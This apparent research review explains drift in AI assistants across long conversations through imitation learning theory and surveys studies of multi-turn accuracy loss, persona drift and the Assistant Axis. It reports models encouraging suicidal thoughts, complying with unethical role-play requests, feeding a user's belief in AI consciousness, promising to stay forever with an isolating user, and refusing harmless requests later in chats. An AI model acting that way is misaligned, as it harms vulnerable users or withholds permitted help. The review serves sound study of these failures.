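# Why assistant behaviour drifts over long conversations, and what imitation learning theory predicts

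## What is drift, and in what sense is an assistant an imitator?

A language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers messages by predicting text. Its conversations can last dozens or hundreds of turns, where a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. Drift is a change in the assistant's behaviour over a conversation that neither the user nor the developer asked for. For example, an assistant has probably drifted if it answers questions correctly at turn 4 but wrongly at turn 40, even though the questions are no harder. If its answers get shorter because the user asked for shorter ones, that change is not drift.

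Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies programs that learn by copying a skilled performer. A well-known result in the field is that small copying errors can add up with the square of the length of a task. People often offer this result as the explanation of drift. Whether it fits depends on what changes in a long conversation and on how far an assistant is an imitator.

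### How a conversation reaches the model

The model keeps nothing between replies. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to its Claude models as "stateless", meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement for its models. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has to read the earlier text. OpenAI bills for all of that text at each turn, even when the developer passes only a reference to the previous reply.

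The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. It usually opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. In the Claude apps, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this prompt supplies up-to-date information and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. The messages follow in order, including the assistant's earlier replies. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. The system prompt's share of the context therefore shrinks as the chat goes on. A system prompt of 200 words is nearly the whole context at turn 1. If each turn adds 300 words, it is less than one per cent of the context by turn 100.

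The context does not always contain the whole conversation. Several Claude models accept up to a million tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Near the limit, software may replace the early part of the conversation with a summary or drop the oldest messages. An instruction lost this way can no longer affect the reply.

As long as the provider does not swap the model, any systematic difference between turn 1 and turn 50 has to come through the context. The "assistant" text in the context may not have come from the model, since Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant turns themselves. Experimenters can therefore add a mistake to an earlier reply, or remove one, and see what the model writes next.

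### Four things that can decline

"Drift" covers at least four kinds of change.

- **Task accuracy.** A user plans a household budget over thirty turns and gives the rent as 900 at the start. At turn 26 the assistant adds up the monthly costs with a rent of 950.
- **Obedience to standing instructions.** The system prompt limits every answer to two sentences. The assistant keeps to this for a dozen turns, and by turn 20 it is writing paragraphs.
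- **Persona**, the character an assistant presents, with its stated identity, tone, values and limits. A museum's assistant introduces itself as a computer guide with a dry manner. After an hour of talk about consciousness it describes itself as a spirit that lives in the building.
- **Safe handling of risky requests.** At turn 2 the assistant declines to help a user double a dose of sleeping pills and suggests a pharmacist. At turn 45, after a long and friendly exchange, it works out the doubled dose.

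These can come apart. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark that puts test questions to models at points along very long coding sessions, found substantial drift for some models in how they described themselves and in their register, while factual control questions showed almost none. A study that measured only factual accuracy would have called those models stable. (The models were reading a transcript that another model had produced, so the result concerns the effect of a long context, and leaves open what a model's own mistakes do.)

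They can also occur together. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which both persona and safety failed. As Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, its persona moved away from the usual helpful assistant, and it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Providers treat risk that builds up across a conversation as a distinct problem. For example, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for cases in which risk emerges over time.

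Researchers use "persona drift" for movements in opposite directions. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), it means gradual movement away from the personality that the provider specified. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), it means divergence from a role that somebody has assigned to the model, which often ends up at the provider's default instead. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) measured this second kind of drift in models prompted to be sarcastic or cold. Over many turns, the sarcastic models became less adversarial, some more than others, and the cold ones became warmer. The replies were converging on each model's own default style. This could equally be classed as failure to follow a standing instruction, since the instruction set the style. An explanation of persona drift that predicts only movement away from the default does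 not cover these results.

### Learning to drive by copying

The terms of imitation learning are easiest to explain with a driving example. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. A person drove the van at about four miles an hour for about five minutes while the network received camera images of 30 by 32 pixels and learned to output the person's steering direction.

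The state is the situation in which the learner has to decide, here the current image, and the action is the steering direction. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The network and the driver's habits are both policies. The expert is the policy whose behaviour the learner copies, here the driver. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that their theory does not assume the expert is any good. The horizon, written T, is the number of steps in the task. ALVINN could process 25 images a second, so a half-mile drive at its top speed of 20 miles an hour took 90 seconds and had a horizon of about 2,250 steering decisions.

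Behaviour cloning is learning to predict an expert's next action from recordings of the expert. The usual training procedure takes recorded pairs of a state s and an action a, and searches for the policy π that maximises the average of log π(a | s). This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a program to label photographs, and the learner does not have to take any actions itself during training.

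Pomerleau saw that recordings of a competent driver contain no examples of getting back to the middle of the road, because the driver stays there. When the network drives, it will sometimes stray and face images unlike those it trained on. He therefore shifted and rotated each image in software to make fourteen extra views of the road from the wrong position, and paired each with a steering direction that would bring the van back. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) explain more generally that a learned policy influences the states it will meet later, whereas the standard theory of supervised learning assumes that test cases arrive independently of what the learner does. A difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use is called a distribution shift, and here the learner causes it by its own actions.

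### The same terms in a conversation

Text generation fits this scheme closely. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the language model as the policy. The next state is the old text with the new token appended. For a conversation, it is often more natural to treat a whole reply as one action.

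| Term | ALVINN | Conversation, one token per step | Conversation, one turn per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Current camera image | All text so far, including the unfinished reply | The context, ending with the user's latest message |
| Action | Steering direction | Next token | Whole reply |
| Policy | The network | The language model | The language model |
| Expert | Human driver | Writer of the training text | Writer of the example replies |
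| Source of the next state | Motion of the van along the road | The added token | The added reply and the user's next message |
| Horizon T | Number of steering decisions | Number of tokens the assistant writes | Number of turns |

The choice of step matters a good deal. A conversation of 40 turns with replies of 300 tokens has a horizon of 40 if each turn is a step and 12,000 if each token is, and an error rate of one per cent means something quite different in each case. If turns are the steps, the user also acts between them and may correct a mistake, fail to notice it, or build on it, none of which the model controls.

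The meaning of "error" changes too. There is roughly one right way to steer round a bend, but a question has many good answers, so a reply can differ from the expert's without being wrong. In the simplest imitation theory, an error is any mismatch with the expert. Studies of conversations mostly count practical failures instead, such as wrong answers or broken instructions, so their error rates are not the same quantity as the theory's.

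### Which parts of training copy an expert

The first stage of building an assistant is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that a pretrained model already works as a crude assistant when given a dialogue to continue. One early method placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model then replied helpfully because helpful replies were the likely continuation, which suggests that earlier turns can strongly shape later ones.

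Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects example conversations with good replies, and training raises the probability of each token the expert wrote. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, calls this stage imitation. The model learns to do what the expert did, but not what to do when a situation matches none of the examples, much like a self-driving van trained only on driving in the middle of the road.

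Pretraining and fine-tuning are both behaviour cloning, as Sun and van der Schaar classify them. In fine-tuning, the expert being copied is whoever wrote the example replies, while in pretraining it is everyone whose writing is in the collection, including careless and hostile people. A model that copied all these people perfectly would not always be a good assistant, because when one speaker in a conversation keeps making mistakes, the most likely continuation may well contain another mistake.

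In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, as with a mathematics problem, or from a second model trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. The model has no expert action to copy, and it trains on its own text, at least within the reply. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats supervised fine-tuning as a special case of a standard reinforcement-learning update, in which the text comes from a fixed set of recordings and every recorded token receives the same positive weight. In reinforcement learning, both the text and the weights can vary.

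An assistant that has been through all three stages is thus only partly an imitator, but the last stage does not erase what it learned in the first two. As Sun and van der Schaar describe the common method of learning from human preferences, training penalises the model for moving far from a reference policy. That reference is usually the fine-tuned model, which was itself trained by imitation. The theory of behaviour cloning therefore applies directly to pretraining and fine-tuning, and to the finished assistant only to the extent that it keeps the behaviour it learned in those stages.

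### Errors in total and errors per turn

A long conversation contains more errors than a short one even if the assistant's error rate never rises. If the assistant errs at turn t with probability p_t, the expected number of errors in T turns is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T. At a constant rate of 2 per cent, that is 0.2 errors in 10 turns, 1 in 50 and 2 in 100. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 18 per cent in 10 turns, 64 per cent in 50 and 87 per cent in 100. A user could honestly report that very long chats nearly always go wrong somewhere, although turn 100 is no riskier than turn 1. Capping the number of turns therefore reduces the expected number of errors per conversation, whether or not the error rate changes as the conversation goes on.

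Now suppose the error rate starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points each turn. The expected total is 1.3 errors in 50 turns and 5 in 100, so the total grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. The well-known bound, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, limits the total number of mistakes but does not by itself give the rate at any particular turn.

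Records of real use show why both figures are needed. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports on 449 sessions between older adults and a voice assistant, averaging just under ten assistant turns each. In its annotations, 455 of 4,338 assistant turns were marked as drift, about 10 per cent, yet 160 sessions, or 36 per cent, had at least one such turn. If drift had occurred independently in each turn at the overall rate, about two thirds of sessions would have contained some, so it must have been concentrated in a minority of sessions. The rate also changed within sessions: in five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle, rather than climbing steadily to the end. This change may partly reflect what the assistant was supposed to be doing at that point in the session.

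The first question about drift is whether the error rate at a given turn rises as a conversation goes on, when the user's requests stay equally hard. If it does, the second question is whether compounding error is the reason. In compounding error, one mistake leads the model into unfamiliar situations where further mistakes are more likely. Alternatively, a long context might do the same harm even if the model had made no mistakes.

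## Do assistants become less reliable at tasks as a conversation goes on?

To test whether an assistant's error rate rises over a conversation, researchers have to hold the difficulty of the task constant. One way is to give a model the same task in a single message and then spread over several turns, and compare the scores. Laban and Hayashi (2025) did this for 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, and several later studies use their method.

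### Splitting one instruction over several turns

Laban and Hayashi took instructions from existing benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with fixed scoring rules. One is a school arithmetic problem about how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. They split the problem into five pieces, which they call shards. The first shard gives the overall aim of finding out how long Jay needs before the snowball fight. The other four add that he is fighting his sister, how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he needs, and how fast they melt.

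Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has the full list of shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation. The model under test is not told that the request is incomplete. Whenever it gives a full answer, the software scores that answer, and the conversation ends once an answer is correct or the shards run out. This rule is generous because it allows several tries, but early answers are often wrong. A model that answers before receiving the shard about melting will probably say three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only twelve.

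The experiment covered six tasks:

- writing Python functions
- writing database queries
- writing commands for other software
- solving arithmetic problems
- writing captions for tables of data
- summarising about twenty documents with citations

There were 600 instructions in all. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, which came to more than 200,000 conversations.

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split across several messages, and scores fell by 39 per cent on average. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 out of 100 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models that were better at the single-message version lost about as much as weaker ones. Two models that reason at length before they reply, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

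Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, which might lose information. To check this, Laban and Hayashi listed all the shards in a single message. The models kept 95.1 per cent of their original score on average, so the rewording explains only a small part of the drop in performance.

Models seem to do worse when they attempt a full answer early in the conversation. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth averaged 30.9 points, while those in which it waited until the last fifth averaged 64.4. This comparison is observational, so it does not prove that answering early caused the lower scores. For example, models may answer early more often on some kinds of problem.

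The strongest models in this study were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their makers have released several generations since. The size of the loss in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to its size today.

### A lower score or a less predictable one?

An average can fall because a model can no longer do the task, or because it does the task well in some conversations and badly in others. Laban and Hayashi separated these with two measures, which they calculate from repeated runs of the same instruction:

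- **Aptitude** is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly how well the model does when things go well.
- **Unreliability** is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between good runs and bad ones.

Suppose a model summarises the same documents in ten separate conversations and scores 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90 and 90. The average is 61. The 90th percentile is 90 and the 10th is 20, so aptitude is 90 and unreliability, the gap between them, is 70. If the same model scores 90 every time it gets the instruction in one message, its aptitude is the same in both settings, but in the ten conversations its unreliability is 70 points higher and its average is 29 points lower.

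In the actual experiments, splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16 per cent on average and raised unreliability by 112 per cent. For a typical instruction, good and bad runs scored about 50 points apart.

These figures need care because answers on four of the six tasks are either right or wrong, and score 100 or 0. If a model succeeds in six runs out of ten, or even three, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th is 0, so it has perfect aptitude and the worst possible unreliability. A model whose success rate fell from nine in ten to three in ten on every instruction would show no loss of aptitude. On these tasks, a small loss of aptitude means only that the model can still succeed sometimes.

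Randomness in how models choose words explains only part of the unreliability. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability on single messages fell from 17.8 to 2.8, but in split conversations it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also at its lowest. Models can still respond differently to the same input at this setting, and Laban and Hayashi suggest that a difference of one token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

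### Newer models

Newer models still perform worse when instructions are split. On a similar set of tasks, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) measured performance gaps between complete and split instructions of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o.

Real users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations of up to seven turns in which the simulated user reveals some details late, corrects others, and starts on a related task before moving to the one being scored. By the last turn, the request is the same as the original benchmark task, so the original scoring still applies.

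| Task | GPT 5.5, one message | GPT 5.5, changing request |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 71% |
| Web research | 65% | 57% |
| Repairing software | 86% | 80% |

Some models' scores barely fell on the software task. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 86 to 84 per cent, a difference of one task out of fifty, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76. Three others, including GPT 5.1, fell to zero. Tack and colleagues report that several models, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls in a turn, so at least some of these drops depend on the limit.

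In a further test on the arithmetic problems, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added more changes to the conversation. But each change leaves an outdated fact in the context that the model has to ignore, so the changing version is harder than the original, apart from being longer.

### Later requests in the same conversation

Other studies score the assistant's response to each request in a conversation and test whether the later scores are lower. This is closer to ordinary use, where people ask one thing and then another.

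Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, tested nine models on 2,620 conversations that require using online services. A conversation might open with a vague question about when a big game is on. The model has to find out which sport and team the user means, look up the answer, and then handle two follow-up requests. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 74.7 per cent of first requests, 65.4 per cent of first follow-ups and 68.6 per cent of second follow-ups. GPT-5.4-mini fell only from 57.6 to 55.5 per cent, but it started much lower. All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request, and most of each model's decline came at the first follow-up.

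The scoring may exaggerate this decline. A language model judges each request separately and is shown only the information that the assistant looked up for that request. If the assistant correctly reuses a fact it found earlier, the judge may mark the answer as unsupported. This can happen only on follow-ups. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge the problem but have not measured its effect. Their human annotators mostly agreed with the judge about which requests had succeeded, but overall agreement could hide a bias against follow-ups.

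Scores show a similar fall when models answer real patients' medical questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) collected threads from a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer questions, and put the patients' questions from 238 threads to five models in their original order. Each model saw its own earlier answers. A judge model, GPT-4o, compared every answer with the doctor's and gave it 100, 50 or 0. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the first question, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third. Its average then levelled off, at 61.4 on the fourth to sixth questions and 60.4 after that. The later averages come from fewer threads, since only 109 had a fourth question, and the last average is based on 24 answers.

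Munnangi and Savage also tested whether the models' own bad answers caused the decline. They replaced each model's earlier answers with the doctors' answers and asked the follow-up questions again. GPT-5's score on the third question fell from 59.0 to 50.0. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also got worse, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 3.6 points. Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline comes from harder follow-up questions.

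This is good evidence that the earlier answers did not cause most of the decline. It is weaker evidence that the questions were harder, because the swap also shortened the earlier answers from an average of 386 words by GPT-5 to 62 by the doctors, which removed a lot of text that GPT-5 could have built on. A more direct test would be to put each follow-up question in a single message, with the background it needs, and measure how well the models answer.

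Munnangi and Savage also found that wrong answers cluster. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6 per cent of the time straight after a wrong answer, but only 6.3 per cent of the time after a fully correct one. One error may lead to another, but the clustering could also occur because some patients' problems are harder than others, and a hard thread would produce several wrong answers.

### Asking the same question later

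If length is harmful in itself, the same question should be harder after twenty turns than at the start. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, tested this with 999 yes-or-no questions from a benchmark called BoolQ. They asked each question on its own and after 5, 10, 15 and 20 earlier turns. The earlier turns were of four kinds:

- routine confirmations with no real content
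- discussion of related topics
- discussion of invented terms
- attempts to push the model towards the wrong answer

As the conversation got longer, the odds of a correct rather than a wrong answer rose in eight of the twelve combinations of three models and four kinds of conversation. Three combinations showed no clear change. The odds fell only for Qwen2.5 when the earlier turns were misleading. Qwen2.5 also became less likely to say that it didn't know, so it gave wrong answers more confidently.

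Length alone did not make these models less accurate. But all three are small, and DeepSeek-7B answered only 14 per cent of the questions correctly when asked directly, so it had much more room to improve than to decline. The questions also don't depend on earlier turns, so a model can answer them well while ignoring the conversation. It could not do that with a task that a user had spent twenty turns explaining.

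Neergaard and colleagues criticise Laban and Hayashi for testing only short conversations and not comparing different lengths. This is fair of the main experiment, but Laban and Hayashi also ran a smaller one that varied the number of turns. They divided each of 31 instructions into two to eight shards. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with two shards, and further splitting made little difference. So in that experiment too, having more turns was not the main problem.

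*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) found little effect of length in emotional conversations. Eleven people held 200 conversations with language models and recorded how they felt and what they thought of each reply. Eleven models then read the conversations turn by turn and tried to predict these records. The models' scores did not differ significantly between conversations of up to six turns and longer ones. But only 38 conversations were longer than six turns, and none went beyond 11, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

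When the models answered yes-or-no questions about how the original assistant had behaved, their accuracy fell slightly over a conversation, from 0.866 in the first third to 0.832 in the last. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that later questions may be harder because the topic wanders or the behaviour becomes more ambiguous. The models were also reading other models' replies, so the result excludes any effect of their own mistakes.

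Earlier replies that the model didn't write can even help it. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken conversation, gives each model earlier assistant turns that people have checked, which serve as examples of following the user's instructions. It found that adding turns did not automatically make the task harder. It also notes that turns can be any length, so the number of turns is a weak measure of how much the model has to read.

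Strong models can lose little accuracy when there is a lot to read. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether assistants can use evidence from earlier in a history of text and images. GPT-5 kept 94.0 per cent of its correct answers when the conversation's depth rose from 0 to a level labelled 80k. Several smaller open models lost far more.

### Turns, pieces and harder questions

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Scores can be lower later in a conversation because there have been more turns, because the information arrived in pieces, or because the later questions are harder.

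| Comparison | More turns | Information in pieces | Different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and Hayashi: one message or shards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tack and colleagues: one message or a changing request | Yes | Yes, with corrections | No |
| Gholami and colleagues: first request or follow-ups | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Munnangi and Savage: first question or later ones | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Neergaard and colleagues: same question after 0 to 20 turns | Yes | No | No |
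| Lubrano and colleagues: early or late turns | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Translation helps to separate the effect of having more turns from the effect of receiving information in pieces. Laban and Hayashi asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to translate ten-sentence German documents into English, giving them either the whole document at once or two sentences per turn. Neither model did worse over several turns. Each pair of sentences can mostly be translated without the others, whereas a new shard of the snowball problem can change the whole answer. The scoring method compares words and phrases with a human translation, so it may have missed problems that span the whole document.

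Tests with images gave a similar result. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, asked questions about images that could be split into layers, such as the background and each object. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 69.3 per cent correctly when it saw the whole image, 64.2 per cent when it received the layers separately in one message, and 62.1 per cent when it received one layer per turn. Most of the loss therefore came from splitting up the image rather than from spreading the layers over several turns.

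Luna scored about four points lower when the question was split and the picture was left whole. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, dropped much further, from 40.8 to 14.2 per cent. Teja and colleagues may have made the test easier by telling the models that information might arrive over several turns, which Laban and Hayashi had not done.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes. It tested assistants that search a collection of documents before they answer, using 750 questions that each depend on several linked facts and 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. It scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. When the search used everything the user had said so far, splitting the question across messages lowered the score by 5.1 points, or 11.7 per cent. Unreliability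 rose by 47 per cent, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

Like the 2025 study, Handa and Azad also tested a version with all the clues in one message. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording the question as a list of clues lowered the score by about 5.8 points, and spreading those clues over several turns then raised it by about 0.6. Searches based on the reworded question were worse at finding the right documents, and searching again at every turn gave the assistant more chances to find them. Handa and Azad also counted the best answer from anywhere in the conversation, which favours the version with more turns. When the models answered without searching, rewording lowered the score by 2.5 points and spreading the clues out lowered it by a further 1.5.

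Despite the small gain from extra turns, the models were worse at putting evidence together when it arrived over several turns. Handa and Azad looked at cases in which the assistant had found every document it needed in both the single-message and split versions of the same question. The split version still scored 11.6 points lower.

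## Do an assistant's persona and safeguards hold in long conversations?

Researchers usually look for changes in an assistant's persona or caution by asking it the same test question at several points in a conversation, so that later questions are no harder than earlier ones.

### Eight turns between two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user, and the other was tested. For example, the tested copy might be told to always reply in French, and its partner to be very happy.

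After eight turns, the researchers went back to each one, replaced the partner's message with a test question (such as what to do in London as a tourist), and had the tested copy reply again. A short program scored each reply from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that it was in French.

The experiment used 100 system prompts, which set languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember. In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompt less closely as the conversation went on, and the decline was significant within eight turns. GPT-3.5 drifted too. The first version of the paper, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, called this persona drift. The later name, instruction drift, fits better because only one of the five groups of prompts concerned character.

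The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instructions. It could see the partner's messages but not the instructions themselves, so it was probably picking up the style of the text in its context. Drift also appeared when the partner had no instructions, but even then the tested copy could have been copying its partner's ordinary English, which would be enough to make it break an instruction to speak French.

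Li and colleagues suspected attention decay, where the model gives less weight to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Their models are now very old, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a 2026 study that found the same decline in instruction-following across several model architectures.

### Assigned characters over a hundred turns

Two chatbots in conversation are an unusual case, because each one's drift can increase the other's. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Persistent Personas?* by fixing the user's messages in advance. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, with each model writing its own replies for more than 100 turns. These conversations were longer than 99.99 per cent of those in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use.

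In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character, asking, for example, about its favourite book. In the other half, the user asked for everyday help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked test questions at each cut.

The models kept to their characters less as both kinds of conversation went on, and the decline was faster when the user wanted everyday help. Even the longest conversations fitted well within the models' context limits, so running out of context did not cause the decline. Larger models held their characters better, but they also lost some of them.

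The replies moved towards the model's default style rather than becoming erratic. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire came to resemble the answers they gave with no character assigned. The researchers also counted the word patterns that distinguished a character's replies from the default ones, and found 41 per cent fewer at the end of the conversation than at the start.

This made the models safer. At the start, a model playing a character was more likely than the default assistant to comply with a harmful request. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered in character when asked how to hurt someone badly, but refused the same request after 102 turns. Refusals of harmless requests also became more common in the interviews. For example, when playing another character, the same model at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television programme, but later refused.

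So a long conversation does not always weaken safeguards. But these users never pressed for anything dangerous, and the models were drifting back to a default that developers had trained to be careful. The default itself may also weaken, since in the everyday conversations, models with no assigned character also became worse at following general instructions in later turns.

### Finding the default assistant inside a model

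Lu and colleagues measured movement away from the default using the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the layers of its network produce as it processes each token. Replies written as different characters tend to produce different activations, and the researchers used these differences to find what they call the Assistant Axis.

They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in the following steps:

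1. They listed 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. The model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work.
3. Another language model removed the replies that did not really play the role.
4. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining replies, which gave one list of numbers per role. They did the same for replies in which the model was behaving as its normal self.
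5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the default average.

The axis is v = a − r, where a is the average activation of the default assistant and r is the average across the roles. Researchers measure a reply's position on the axis by projecting its average activation h onto v, using the dot product h · v. A low value means that the reply is far from the default assistant. For example, if activations had only two numbers, and the default replies averaged (5, 2) and the roles (1, 2), the axis would be (4, 0), and a reply's position would depend only on its first number. A real model has thousands of numbers per layer, but the calculation is the same.

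This direction could have been an artifact of the subtraction, so Lu and colleagues checked it in two ways. For one check, they searched for the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, without using the default replies. The result was close to the axis in all three models, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

They also added multiples of v to the activations while the model was writing. When they pushed Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to act as a debugger, it no longer introduced itself as a language model and instead claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. The direction therefore affects what the model writes and is not just a by-product of it.

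### Stable when coding, unstable in therapy

Lu and colleagues then used the axis to follow conversations of up to 15 turns. Other language models played the users, with 100 conversations each for coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophy about AI. The model under test had no system prompt, so any movement was away from its own default.

The models stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three different models played the user.

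The content of the user's messages seems to affect drift much more than the length of the conversation. Fifteen turns of coding did not produce the drift, as they should have if length alone caused it. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the default. The messages that moved it away included emotional disclosures, demands to describe its inner experience, and complaints that it was only performing its training.

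To measure this, Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the position of the next reply. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends most strongly on the latest user message, rather than on the model's previous position.

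Users could still have a lot of power to move the model even though their latest message predicts changes in its position poorly, with an R² of 0.10. Suppose coding messages always put a model at position 8 and emotional ones always put it at 2. In a conversation that stays emotional throughout, the position stays at 2, and any change is noise. The latest message then predicts the position very well and the change hardly at all, even though the messages determine where the model is.

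The high figure may also partly reflect the earlier conversation. A message about grief shows that the conversation is a therapy conversation, and earlier messages and replies probably had the same tone. A better test would predict each position from both the latest message and the previous position, and compare their contributions.

One of the study's example conversations suggests that the movement is reversible. It opened with an instruction for Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and the model's position moved far from the assistant end. When the user turned to practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the position returned to the normal range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but after that it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

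Compounding error requires the model's earlier replies to make its later ones worse. The results point to the user's messages as the more immediate cause of drift, but users write those messages partly in response to the assistant. If an assistant answers a lonely person with declarations of lasting friendship, that person may well confide more, and the next message will then push the model further. The assistant's earlier replies would still be part of the cause.

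### Does leaving the default lead to harm?

Lu and colleagues tested this with conversations of only two turns. In the first turn, they asked Qwen or another model to play one of the 275 roles and answer an innocent question. In the second, they made a harmful request, such as one about running a ransomware attack. The further the model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more often its next answer was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52.

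Squaring those figures shows that position accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harmful answers. The role itself also matters. Angels and demons were about equally far from the default assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies near the assistant end. Moving away from the default seems to make harmful behaviour possible but not certain.

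This test used a role prompt to move the model all at once, so it does not show that gradual movement over many turns has the same effect. The evidence for that comes from a few example conversations. In one, Qwen said early on that it was not aware in the way a person is. By the time the simulated user had become convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen was telling the user, "You're touching the edges of something real". In another, it promised to stay forever with a user who was cutting off contact with other people.

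When the researchers replayed these conversations with the same user messages, but without letting the activations move far from the default, Qwen responded more safely. This is reasonable evidence that the shift contributed to the harm. But all three models are small by current standards, and none of them reasoned before replying in these tests.

### Coding sessions with thousands of steps

Coding keeps a model close to its default for 15 turns, but programmers now work with assistants for far longer. *ContextEcho* collected 57 real sessions from 29 donors, each with 28 to 2,484 user turns. Its main comparison tested 23 models on a session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 assistant steps, such as editing files and running programs.

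At 12 points in that session, the researchers copied the conversation, added an unrelated question and discarded the copy, so that no question could affect a later one. The main set had five questions about the assistant as a programmer, including one about its favourite programming language. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but after the session it might choose Python and explain why.

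Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 3, where 0 meant the reply had lost the usual assistant manner. For comparison, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length and number of turns. The drift score is the filler score minus the real-session score, so the harm done by length alone should cancel out.

Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored close to zero. A September 2026 extension found a drift of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, so newer models still differ widely.

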